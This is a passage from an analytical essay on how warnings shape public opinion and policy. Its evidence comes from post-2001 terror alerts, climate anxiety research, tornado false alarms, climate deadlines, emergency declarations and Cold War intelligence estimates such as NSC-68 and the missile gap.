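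A 50% rise can also be tiny in absolute terms. If two in every 10,000 households bought offsets before, a 50% rise would add only one more per 10,000. Buying an offset is a personal action, so the result is weak evidence about policy support.

A stronger test would randomize where people see a message. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) did this in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, using about $2 million of advertising for a governor seeking re-election. They randomly varied when the ads began in different media markets and how many ran, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. A broadcaster could test a disaster film similarly by showing it a month earlier in randomly chosen regions. Researchers could then survey people in both sets of regions, whether or not they watched, so that neither self-selection nor national news would distort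 the comparison.

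## Terrorist attacks, official alerts and support for security measures

The terror alerts that followed 11 September 2001 warned of another attack like the one Americans had just seen, whereas *The Day After* had frightened people about a war that never happened. The government issuing the alerts was also seeking support for wars and new surveillance powers and, in 2004, re-election. Researchers have measured how the threat affected approval of the president, support for military action and willingness to give up civil liberties.

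### The rally effect

The "rally round the flag" effect, now usually called the rally effect, is a short rise in approval of a leader after an attack or international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described it in a 1970 study of presidential popularity from 1945 to January 1969, which used about 300 polls asking Americans whether they approved of the way the president was handling his job.

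George W. Bush's approval rating was 51% just before the attacks of September 2001 and 86% by the end of that week. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), it reached 90% on 21–22 September, the highest since Gallup's records on this question began in 1938. It then fell by about six points every three months, to 66% a year later.

Earlier rallies were smaller. Gallup recorded a 14-point rise in approval of George H. W. Bush after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, which lasted eight weeks, and an 18-point rise when the Gulf War began the next January. It also recorded two ten-point rises for Bill Clinton in 1998, one when a scandal broke and one when the House of Representatives impeached him. Neither involved a foreign threat, so some of what pollsters record as a rally may be people uniting behind a president, whether or not they are afraid.

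A rally in presidential approval is also weak evidence of support for policy, because someone can approve of the president and oppose a national identity card. The attacks of 2001 were followed by speeches, a war and months of news coverage, any of which could have changed opinion of the president or of security policies.

### Warnings without an attack

An official alert resembles an extinction warning more closely than an attack does, because the harm has not yet happened. Robb Willer, who later worked on the just-world climate experiments, studied alerts as a graduate student. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), he compared the alerts that *The Washington Post* reported between 1 February 2001 and 9 May 2004 with Gallup's approval ratings for Bush. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning,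 according to Southerly Buster (2004), a blog that quoted the study's announcement. Willer adjusted for the war in Afghanistan, the start of the Iraq war and the capture of Saddam Hussein, but not for good economic news or other positive developments.

That leaves open the possibility that one event caused both a warning and a rise in approval. Suppose the arrest of a senior terrorist leads officials to warn of reprisals. The arrest could raise the president's approval even if nobody noticed the warning, but in the study's results the rise would look like an effect of the warning. Good economic news could distort the results in the same way if it happened to come in the same weeks as warnings. Ostrom, Kraitzman and colleagues (2018) found that the economy, terrorism and the Iraq war each had a powerful effect on Bush's approval when that issue was prominent.

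Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, used national or Michigan surveys that were under way on six occasions when the government declared an "orange" alert, meaning a high risk of attack, or gave a similar warning. They compared people interviewed up to the day of the warning with people interviewed in the next six days. Excluding the alert that accompanied Bush's ultimatum to Iraq in March 2003, warnings raised the share of people concerned about an attack within three months by about five points, but the increase had gone a week later. Approval of Bush did not rise after these warnings. There was a clear rise only after the alert that came with the ultimatum, two days before the invasion began, as we would expect from the shared-causes objection.

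Still, Davis and Silver could easily have missed an effect as small as Willer's. When approval is near 50%, a pollster needs about 2,500 interviews before a warning and 2,500 after it to distinguish a rise of 2.75 points from chance. The Michigan surveys had about 1,000 respondents each, and only some of them answered in the critical six days. An alert alone may therefore have raised Bush's approval by a few points for about a week, or not at all.

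An experiment can rule out a shared cause of threat warnings and public support. Willer and Adams (2008), in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, asked 1,282 Americans to rate news articles about savings accounts and hospital technology. A randomly chosen half also read that al-Qaeda was planning an attack, perhaps on the scale of September 11. This half gave homeland security a higher priority, but the two groups did not differ in their approval of President Bush or, overall, in their voting intentions. Among political moderates, 17% of those who read about the threat intended to vote for John McCain, the candidate of Bush's party, compared with 28% of those who did not.

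The result for moderates is less secure than its size suggests, because Willer and Adams reported it after finding no effect in the whole sample, and they had set out theories that predicted movement in either direction. Their explanation is that a threat reminds people of a leader's foreign policy, which helps leaders with popular policies and hurts leaders with unpopular ones. This would account for the Spanish election of March 2004, when, days after bombs killed commuters in Madrid, voters removed a government that had backed the Iraq war.

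It would also fit a reversal that Davis and Silver found in the United States. Soon after the 2001 attacks, 93% of people who were very concerned about another attack approved of Bush, compared with 76% of those not at all concerned. In Michigan in spring 2004, the figures were 29% and 59%. Disapproval of Bush may partly explain the concern, since people who thought he had mishandled Iraq had a reason to expect more terrorism.

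Willer nonetheless told Stanford News (2015) that increased support for sitting leaders was probably the most reliable finding in research on the political effects of terrorism. That finding fits Bush's first years in office better than Spain in 2004 or Willer's own experiment.

### How television covered the alerts

Most Americans heard about alerts from the news. *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro, 2007) analysed the evening programmes of ABC, CBS and NBC from October 2001 to December 2004. All 23 reports of a raised alert level, national or local, were lead stories, compared with only 13% of reports of a lowered one. A rise in the national level received an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds of coverage, and a reduction 1 minute 34 seconds. In May 2003, CBS used 642 words to report a rise and 43 words to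 report its reversal ten days later. NBC did not mention the reversal.

Uneven coverage of this kind does not seem to have kept people alarmed for long after a danger had passed. By Davis and Silver's measure, concern usually fell back within a week, which was less time than officials took to lift the May 2003 alert.

Nacos and colleagues also found that Bush's approval was higher in months when officials issued more warnings (a correlation of 0.68), and concluded that emphasising the threat tended to help him. But warnings and approval were both high after the attacks and declined over the next three years, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt that conclusion. Each extra official statement in a month went with a rating for Bush's handling of terrorism about four points higher. If each statement had caused that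 increase, the seven that officials made in July 2002 would have raised the rating by about 28 points, but it rose by four.

### The alert level before the 2004 election

On 1 August 2004, just after the Democratic convention, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge announced an alert for financial targets in New York, Washington and Newark. He told reporters that the information resulted from "the president's leadership in the war against terror". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?* (2009), Ridge later wrote that he regretted inserting language in the alert that he had come to think might have been politically motivated.

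Ridge's memoir also describes a dispute that October, after Osama bin Laden released a video days before the election. UPI (2009) reports that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pushed for an orange alert. In passages quoted in Time's *What Tom Ridge Actually Says In His New Book*, Ridge says that nobody in his department agreed, and that he wondered, "Is this about security or politics?" The alert level did not change.

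Bush's domestic security adviser, Frances Townsend, replied that politics had never played a role, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush’s homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts* reports. Ridge then softened his account, saying in ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level* that he was not second-guessing his colleagues and had not meant to suggest they were playing politics.

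The October dispute is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a threatening message from bin Laden is a plausible reason to want an alert, and Ridge reports his own suspicion rather than anything Ashcroft or Rumsfeld said about votes. The August announcement is more questionable because it included praise for a candidate in the middle of a campaign. Intelligence about particular buildings could justify the alert but not the praise, which may have been partisan even if the warning was accurate.

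Officials had a possible motive for issuing alerts, whether or not the alerts won votes. Nacos and colleagues quote Bush as later saying of the bin Laden video, "I thought it was going to help."

### Perceived threat and anxiety

A person can think an attack is likely without feeling scared. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured perceived threat and anxiety separately in telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They gauged threat mainly by how concerned people were about further attacks on the country, and anxiety mainly by how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. About 86% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but only 30% had felt frightened at least sometimes.

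The table shows how predicted support changes, in percentage points, when either perceived threat or anxiety rises from low to high and the other stays the same. The predictions are for a white man with no party loyalty, moderate politics and otherwise average characteristics.

| Measure | Share in favour | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More military action, even with significant US casualties | 72% | +21 | −14 |
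| Bush's performance as president | 90% | +10 | −8 |
| National identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Monitoring ordinary Americans' calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | +23 | +1 (not clearly different from zero) |

Huddy and colleagues attribute the split over military action to anxious people's desire to avoid risk. Attacking terrorists abroad might provoke them to strike again, whereas introducing an identity card would not. The researchers had suggested that anxiety might also increase support for domestic security measures as a form of protection, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

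These are correlations from a survey. The anxiety questions covered "the terrorist attacks and the U.S. response", so opponents of the war may have been reporting their feelings about the war. The team checked this a year later by asking some of the same people only about anti-American terrorists. Anxiety was still correlated with opposition to military action, this time against Iraq.

If the correlations do reflect causes, knowing that a message alarmed people is not enough to predict its effect on support. People who perceive more threat also tend to be more anxious, and anxiety can offset the effect of perceived threat. In the team's model, the coefficients for military action are 0.28 for perceived threat and −0.25 for anxiety, so a warning that raised both by one standard deviation would leave support almost unchanged. For the identity card, the coefficients are 0.21 and 0.10, so the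 same warning would raise support.

*Threat, Politics, and Attitudes*, a review of the psychology of rally effects, argues that anger explains these effects better than anxiety and the desire for security do. In *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven Shifts* (2025), three experiments with 2,395 people supported the idea that anger is the main cause of attitude changes after terrorism. The changes were also relatively narrow, which counts against the idea that a threat makes people more willing to accept whatever a government proposes.

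### Civil liberties and trust

Support for giving up civil liberties also depends on how much people trust the government. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans shortly after the 2001 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than others to make the trade. In a Michigan State University announcement, Davis said that more than half of respondents feared that a biological attack could affect them or their families, yet Americans seemed to be "holding fast to most civil liberties".

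Trust in the authorities affects support for security measures in some of the same ways that response efficacy affects how people respond to a health message. Someone who expects the police to misuse a surveillance law has little reason to think the law would make them safer, even if the terrorist threat is real.

Trust in government was unusually high just after the 2001 attacks. An Independent Institute review of a later book by Davis reports that more than 60% of the population trusted the government then, the highest share since 1966, and that about 30% did by late 2004. The public was therefore both frightened and trusting when the government asked for new powers in 2001. Three years later, a similar level of fear would probably have produced less support for them.

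Fear may itself produce some trust. Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister ran experiments in which some participants read a news story about terrorist threats. According to Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009), these participants blamed Bush less for failures that included faulty intelligence on Iraq and lapses in homeland security. The pair found similar deference to leaders in Mexico. In their own summary, which Schneier reproduces in *Public Reactions to Terrorist Threats*, they add that threat also made people express more distrust, so people can evidently be lenient towards a leader while being suspicious of others.

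In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian study anxiety about terrorism, immigration, public health and climate change. They report that anxiety can push people towards trusting the government in a crisis, which leaves them open to manipulation. Anxious people also look for information, but according to Syracuse University's account of the research, they tend to find and remember the threatening parts, so reading more can leave them more alarmed.

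Albertson and Gadarian found that anxiety increased support for protective policies, which seems to conflict with the results of Huddy and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller for military action than for surveillance, because anxious people in 2001 may not have seen war as protective. Whether a reader sees a treaty to prevent extinction as protective could depend on whether they worry more about the technology or about a rival country getting it first.

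### When the danger is extinction

After 2001, officials did not have to persuade anyone that terrorists could kill thousands of people. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat*, points out that Americans accepted the threat of terrorism while a great many remained largely unmoved by warnings about global warming. Facts could also reduce the fear of terrorism. Peace Science Digest describes a national survey in which Daniel Silverman, Daniel Kent and Christopher Gelpi told people how the risk of terrorism compared with other risks. Fewer people then reported fear, and the change was still there two weeks later. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so people who warn of it and people who try to calm the audience both have less evidence to draw on.

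Terrorism also has perpetrators, whom people can hate and attack. If anger drives much of the public reaction to terrorism, a warning about an accidental leak from a virus laboratory should produce a weaker reaction, or one directed at whoever seems to be at fault. Anger at the laboratory's owners could help a licensing bill, while anger at a foreign government could make a treaty harder to reach.

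The largest difference between terrorism alerts and extinction warnings may be that Bush already had the powers people wanted him to use. He could order air strikes, his officials could change the alert level within hours, and his approval rose when he was visibly in charge. Scientists and campaigners who warn of extinction lack such powers, and they usually ask for a law or treaty that does not exist yet. If the government has ignored the danger, a successful warning could lower its approval, as the Madrid bombings seem to have done.

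New controls would also give someone power. A licensing law for virus laboratories requires some trust in the inspectors, and a treaty requires trust in foreign governments as well. Davis and Silver's results suggest that people without this trust may reject the controls even when they are frightened. But Davis and Silver asked Americans about giving up their own liberties, and people may demand less trust when the restrictions fall on laboratories or armies, as many Americans did over the nuclear freeze.

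## Effects of repeated alarm over months and years

After a terrorism alert, Americans' concern about an attack usually fell back within a week. Climate warnings have continued for decades, so most people hear a new one before they have forgotten the last. Years of repetition could distress people, lead them to ignore warnings or distract them from other problems, but could also give a protest movement time to grow. A twenty-minute experiment cannot detect these effects, so researchers have followed the same people over time and studied what happened when real warnings were issued.

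### Distress among young people

In *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. Three-quarters said the future was frightening, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives.

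Participants learned how long the survey was before they started, but not what it was about, so people preoccupied with the climate had no special reason to begin. About a third of those who began did not finish, and they may have cared less about the climate. The combined figures also give Finland the same weight as India, so 59% is not an estimate for the world's young people. Avaaz, a campaign group, funded the survey and arranged the fieldwork but took no part in the analysis.

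It is unclear how much of this distress comes from warnings. Worry tended to be greater in poorer countries that climate change had affected more directly. Among the richer countries, it was highest in Portugal, where wildfires had increased dramatically and young people may have been reacting to them. Young people who believed governments were responding badly also tended to be more distressed. That belief could cause distress, but distressed people may also judge governments more harshly.

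Severe anxiety seems to be much rarer than worry. *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024) found very low levels of climate anxiety in a survey of 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used data on people born around Bristol in the early 1990s. It found little evidence that concern about the climate at about age 30 led to worse mental health one or two years later, after adjusting for earlier mental health, income and personality. This result may not apply to people with severe climate anxiety.

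Distress does not necessarily build up, either. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, the average distress score was 18.8 at the start and 18.2 a year later, with a standard deviation of about 10. Another year of climate news seems to have changed these young people's average distress very little.

### From distress to action

The climate activist Greta Thunberg said in 2019 that she wanted people to panic and then act. *What is 'climate anxiety'?* (Dunne, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues of 94 studies and 170,000 adults. People with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing, but were more likely to save energy, take part in activism and support climate policies.

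*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pooled 20 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and environmental behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was stronger for activism and other public action (0.36) than for private habits (0.22). Results varied so much that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some settings people with more anxiety may act less.

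Part of the correlation between climate anxiety and environmental behaviour may come from how questionnaires measure anxiety. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* examined four parts of one anxiety scale among American students. The parts about distress and difficulty functioning had weaker and less consistent links with environmental behaviour than the part about engagement in action, which predicted it, as would be expected if people who say they are engaged also report doing more.

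To find out whether anxiety or action comes first, McLean questioned the same 700 people once a month for five months and compared each person's anxiety and action with their own usual levels. McLean found no sign that people who were more anxious than usual one month did more than usual the next, or that acting made people less anxious a month later. But few participants were very anxious, and a month may be the wrong interval if people write to a politician the same afternoon or take a year to join a campaign.

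Action may also cause distress. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 young environmental activists and volunteers in the UK, along with 90 other young people. After six months, the activists and volunteers scored about five points higher for climate distress than others who had started at the same level. After a year, they scored about eight points lower on a combined measure of distress and disruption to daily life, but there was no longer a clear difference in distress alone. Their wellbeing was better at both points.

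If activism makes people more distressed at first, some of the correlation in the pooled surveys comes from action causing distress. However, Thompson's participants chose their own groups, and almost half had dropped out by the last survey. Those who dropped out may have included activists who burned out, which would make activism look better for people than it is.

Activists told Thompson and colleagues that anger and fear were reasons to act, while other young people described feeling powerless and avoiding the subject. Witte's theory predicts this division between people who think they can reduce a danger and people who don't. The second group may be large, since 71.5% of the young Australians did not believe their own actions were making a difference to climate change. Overall, the evidence is weak both that distress pushes people into activism and that it usually paralyses them.

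### Crying wolf

Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later ones, because forecasters issue many warnings and usually learn within hours whether a tornado came. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Using casualty records avoids relying on what people say they would do. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the model missed, such as how easily residents can see a tornado coming.

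In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents seemed not to know how often warnings had been wrong, which would have kept those errors from reducing their trust. Their estimates of the false alarm share were unrelated to the real figures, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

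On average, about 87% of warnings in the counties where this study's participants lived were false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Because almost everyone lived with an inaccurate warning service, the study was a poor test of what an accurate one would achieve. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely are more likely both to remember the false ones and to take shelter.

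Lim and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. In an experiment by Bliss, people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Both results could hold if people revise their estimates of the danger slowly. Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service. Repeated false alarms therefore probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies.

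False alarms may damage trust in extinction warnings more than in tornado warnings, because a treaty's opponents have a strong reason to publicise its supporters' failed predictions, while few people have a reason to publicise a county's tornado record. The record of extinction warnings will also look bad even if the warnings are sound. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and if a treaty prevented the disaster, the warning would look like a false alarm. If a warning accurately gives a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, there is still a 90% chance that the century will pass without one.

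### Twelve years

A warning without a date never expires, but people can easily put off acting on it. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on global warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues trace the 12-year figure to the 2018 report's estimate that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. That is 12 to 34 years after 2018, so the slogan used the earliest date in the range. The slogan also suggested that disaster would come suddenly at the deadline, whereas Asayama and colleagues expect the effects of climate change to be mostly intermittent, slow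 and gradual.

Elsewhere, the IPCC report provided a better basis for the year 2030. In scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Anyone committed to that limit had good reason to demand large cuts within 12 years. But the slogan made it easy to confuse missing an emissions target with the end of civilisation.

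Asayama and colleagues describe how a vague aim became a countdown. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Policymakers later expressed this as a temperature limit, and scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding it. Dividing the budget by annual emissions gives a number of years. Suppose the remaining budget is 480 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year:

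480 / 40 = 12 years.

If emissions halved tomorrow, the same budget would last 24 years. The deadline therefore depends on how much people emit in the meantime, which a countdown clock can easily obscure.

Asayama and colleagues fear that politicians under pressure from a climate deadline will try to extend it instead of cutting emissions. They could redefine success to let temperatures pass the limit and come down later, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Reflecting sunlight would only delay warming, because someone would still have to remove the carbon dioxide. Asayama and colleagues also expect deadlines to appeal mainly to people who are already worried, to put off others, and to damage trust in climate science when the predicted disaster does not arrive. They urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline slogan publicly, since its silence looked like agreement.

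These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements. One of Thompson's participants had wanted to do more for the environment when younger, but described losing hope after hearing that 1.5°C was a tipping point. This shows that hearing about a threshold can discourage someone, but not how often it does.

Some climate deadlines have already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisits "Three years to safeguard our climate", a 2017 *Nature* essay by seven prominent figures in climate policy. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Their claim was about a target, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2020 does not refute it. In 2024 average global warming exceeded 1.5°C for a full year for the first time, although the IPCC's estimate referred to a long-term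 average. Someone who remembers the essay only as "three years to save the planet" may still count it as a false alarm.

### A limited pool of worry

Some psychologists think people have a limited pool of worry, so that a new danger leaves less concern for old ones. The Covid pandemic seems a good test of this idea because it posed a new and immediate threat almost everywhere at once. If the pool were small and fixed, worry about the climate should have fallen sharply.

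Concern about climate change clearly persisted during the pandemic. Hickman and colleagues found widespread worry among young people in May and June 2021, more than a year after the pandemic began. Between November 2021 and May 2022, 41% of respondents in the Bristol study were very concerned about climate change and another 48% were somewhat concerned. McLean cites a 2022 survey by Poushter and colleagues as evidence that the public widely regarded climate change as the greatest global threat.

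These figures count against the strongest version of the idea that people have a limited pool of worry, but they cannot rule out a smaller loss of concern. Hickman and colleagues surveyed people only once, so worry about the climate could have been even higher before the pandemic. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to ask the same people about the climate and their other worries both before and during the pandemic. If the same people became more worried about both Covid and the climate, the pool could not be fixed.

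The form of the question also affects whether concern about the climate appears to fall. Someone's worry about the climate might stay at 7 out of 10 while their worry about disease rises from 1 to 9. If a pollster asks only for the most important problem, this person's answer changes from climate to disease, and the climate appears to have lost support. Questions that ask people to rank crises, like the one Lindahl and colleagues used in Europe, always produce some crowding out of this kind.

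Public attention is probably more limited than people's capacity to worry. A parliament can debate only so many bills, and a newspaper has only one front page. Asayama and colleagues cite research on scarcity suggesting that a tight deadline makes people focus on one problem and neglect others that seem less urgent. An extinction warning could therefore push other subjects out of public debate even if people still worried about them.

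### Declaring an emergency

In December 2016 the council of Darebin, in Melbourne, made what is usually regarded as the first climate emergency declaration by a government. Many more followed the 2018 IPCC report, including declarations by the UK's House of Commons in May 2019 and New Zealand in 2020. Most were statements of intent. The Commons motion was not binding, gave ministers no new powers and suspended no one's rights. By contrast, Donald Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border gave him legal authority to redirect military funds to a barrier.

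The British case also shows how hard it is to tell what a declaration achieves. In June 2019, weeks after the Commons vote, the UK adopted a legally binding target of net-zero emissions by 2050. It would probably have done so without the declaration. Ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, a week after the IPCC report, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the vote. The IPCC report may have contributed more to the law than the declaration did.

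Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* summarises a 2021 article by James Patterson and colleagues on the political effects of emergency frames. They argue that these frames can mobilise people by focusing attention and giving new groups a platform, but can also strengthen opponents by increasing polarisation, or leave people too overwhelmed to act. They recommend enough friction to hold politicians' attention without overwhelming them, and they treat emergency language as one tool among several.

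Treating an issue as an emergency is attractive because it speeds up decisions, but that speed is also the main danger. Leaders who decide quickly may curtail people's rights, choose the wrong policy or treat only the symptoms of the problem. Patterson and colleagues think this risk is probably much lower in robust democracies than in highly polarised countries, and may be especially high in authoritarian ones. These reasoned expectations about when emergency frames help or harm do not establish how often each outcome occurs.

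Emergencies also create pressure to return to normal, according to Patterson and colleagues. Returning to normal makes sense after a flood, but climate change requires lasting changes to how economies work. Controls on a technology that could cause extinction might have to last even longer, because the knowledge of how to build it would remain.

A symbolic declaration does not concentrate power by itself, but Asayama and colleagues worry that a government could later use the same rhetoric to justify authoritarian rules or solar geoengineering. Campaigners could reduce this risk by saying which powers they want, who would oversee them and when they would end, since otherwise whoever is in office decides.

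### Alarm and protest movements

Defenders of alarming messages can reply that most experiments measure average opinion, which a movement does not need to shift if it can recruit enough people to organise protests and make politicians respond. If a warning turned one in every thousand of the UK's 67 million people into a protester, there would be 67,000 new protesters, enough for a very large march. In a survey experiment that showed the same warning to 2,000 people, about two would change, and researchers would almost certainly report no effect.

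The best evidence for this reply comes from the months after the IPCC report. Asayama and colleagues, who oppose deadlines, write that headlines about a 12-year deadline sparked widespread calls for radical action. They link these calls to the worldwide school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the proposed Green New Deal in the United States and Britain's emergency declaration. Patterson and colleagues also credit the strikes with drawing attention to climate change in new ways. This response was more visible than any recorded in the short experiments.

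Still, the sequence of events does not prove that the slogan caused the mobilisation. Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report, so the headlines cannot have started the strikes, although they may have helped them spread. Activists were also responding to one another, and may have used the deadline because they were already mobilising.

Surveys offer some indirect support for this account. Anxiety is more closely associated with collective action than with private habits, and Thompson's activists and volunteers felt more connected to other people after six months. A movement could therefore help distressed people act by giving them company and something to do, even if distress alone rarely leads to action. The fact that deadlines appeal mainly to people who are already worried would also matter less, because those people are the most likely to join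 a protest.

Persuading a legislature to back a proposal is harder than getting it onto the political agenda. The Green New Deal became a major subject of American politics within months of the IPCC report. When the Senate held a procedural vote on it in March 2019, no senator voted in favour. Most Democrats voted "present" to protest what they saw as a Republican stunt, so the result understates their support, but the proposal still did not win a majority.

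## Intelligence assessments used to make a public case

Most legislators know little more about a distant danger than the public does. Campaigners can show them published science, but a government can also draw on intelligence estimates, inquiries, scientific advice and other work that officials commission. Much of this work is secret, so listeners have to trust that the public version matches the private one. Historians can sometimes compare the two using declassified documents and later inquiries.

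An analyst may write, "We judge that the enemy probably has the weapon." A minister who reads this and announces that the enemy has the weapon may be sincere, but has left out the analyst's warning that the claim could be wrong.

### NSC-68

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The following January, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the small team that wrote it. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68* (1950), described issues that could mean the destruction "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". The team expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up of American forces.

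Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the aim of NSC-68 was "to so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). Robert Lovett, who advised Nitze, recommended short "Hemingway sentences". He thought a country that could sell every useless article known to man should be able to sell this story too.

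Acheson made the public case in speeches around the country. He argued in his memoirs that the average citizen might spend ten minutes a day on foreign affairs, so officials had to drop their qualifications and speak bluntly. He thought that if this made their points "clearer than truth", most other educators did the same. Acheson was admitting to simplification, not invention, but dropping qualifications also removes the doubts that analysts record in them.

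A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 1998* describes a bitter dispute among officials over Soviet intentions. Acheson and Nitze saw the Soviet Union as bent on destroying the United States. George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the government's Soviet specialists, thought that Stalin did not want war but would expand wherever he found weakness. Outsiders could not compare Acheson's speeches with NSC-68 because the government kept the document secret until February 1975, according to Air Force Magazine's *NSC-68* (2004).

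The build-up went ahead, and Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* puts the military request at less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and more than $60 billion in 1951. But North Korea invaded the South less than three months after Nitze's team finished the paper, and the war explains public support for rearmament better than a paper the public had not seen.

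The forecast was partly right. The team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and the nuclear researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later estimated that it had about 150 that year. However, the Soviet air force still had no bombers in service that could reach most American cities and return, so a crushing surprise attack was less feasible than one would assume from the number of bombs.

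### The missile gap

In 1957 a panel under Rowan Gaither began studying whether the federal government should build shelters against nuclear attack. More than ninety people took part, including advisers and staff, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The panel widened its study to nuclear defence in general and presented its report to President Eisenhower's National Security Council on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

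The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the spending and kept the report secret, but its contents leaked within weeks. The Washington Post reported that the panel saw the country "in the gravest danger in its history". The public could not read the full text until 1973, after The New York Times appealed the National Security Council's refusal to release it.

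In an internal history, the CIA (1975) traces the controversy over the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, to an intelligence estimate written after the Soviet Union announced a successful missile test in August 1957. Analysts judged that the Soviet programme had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis, but they had very little information about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. A speaker at a 1976 hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production overstated the Gaither panel's role when he said that its report had "invented the first missile gap".

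The analysts made their uncertainty clear in their secret work. One estimate, since published by the Office of the Historian, set out three possible Soviet programmes. Either of the two larger ones would have threatened America's bomber bases early in 1961, while the third was considerably smaller. Newspaper readers saw less of this uncertainty. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, written by someone who worked on the problem for the government, recalls press reports that credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none.

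John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Military Wiki reports that the CIA's director briefed him on the differing estimates that July. Even a fair-minded candidate might have kept raising the subject after the briefing, because some official forecasts were still alarming. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he was reluctant to reveal what they showed. Secrecy can therefore make a false alarm harder to correct, as well as easier for an official to raise.

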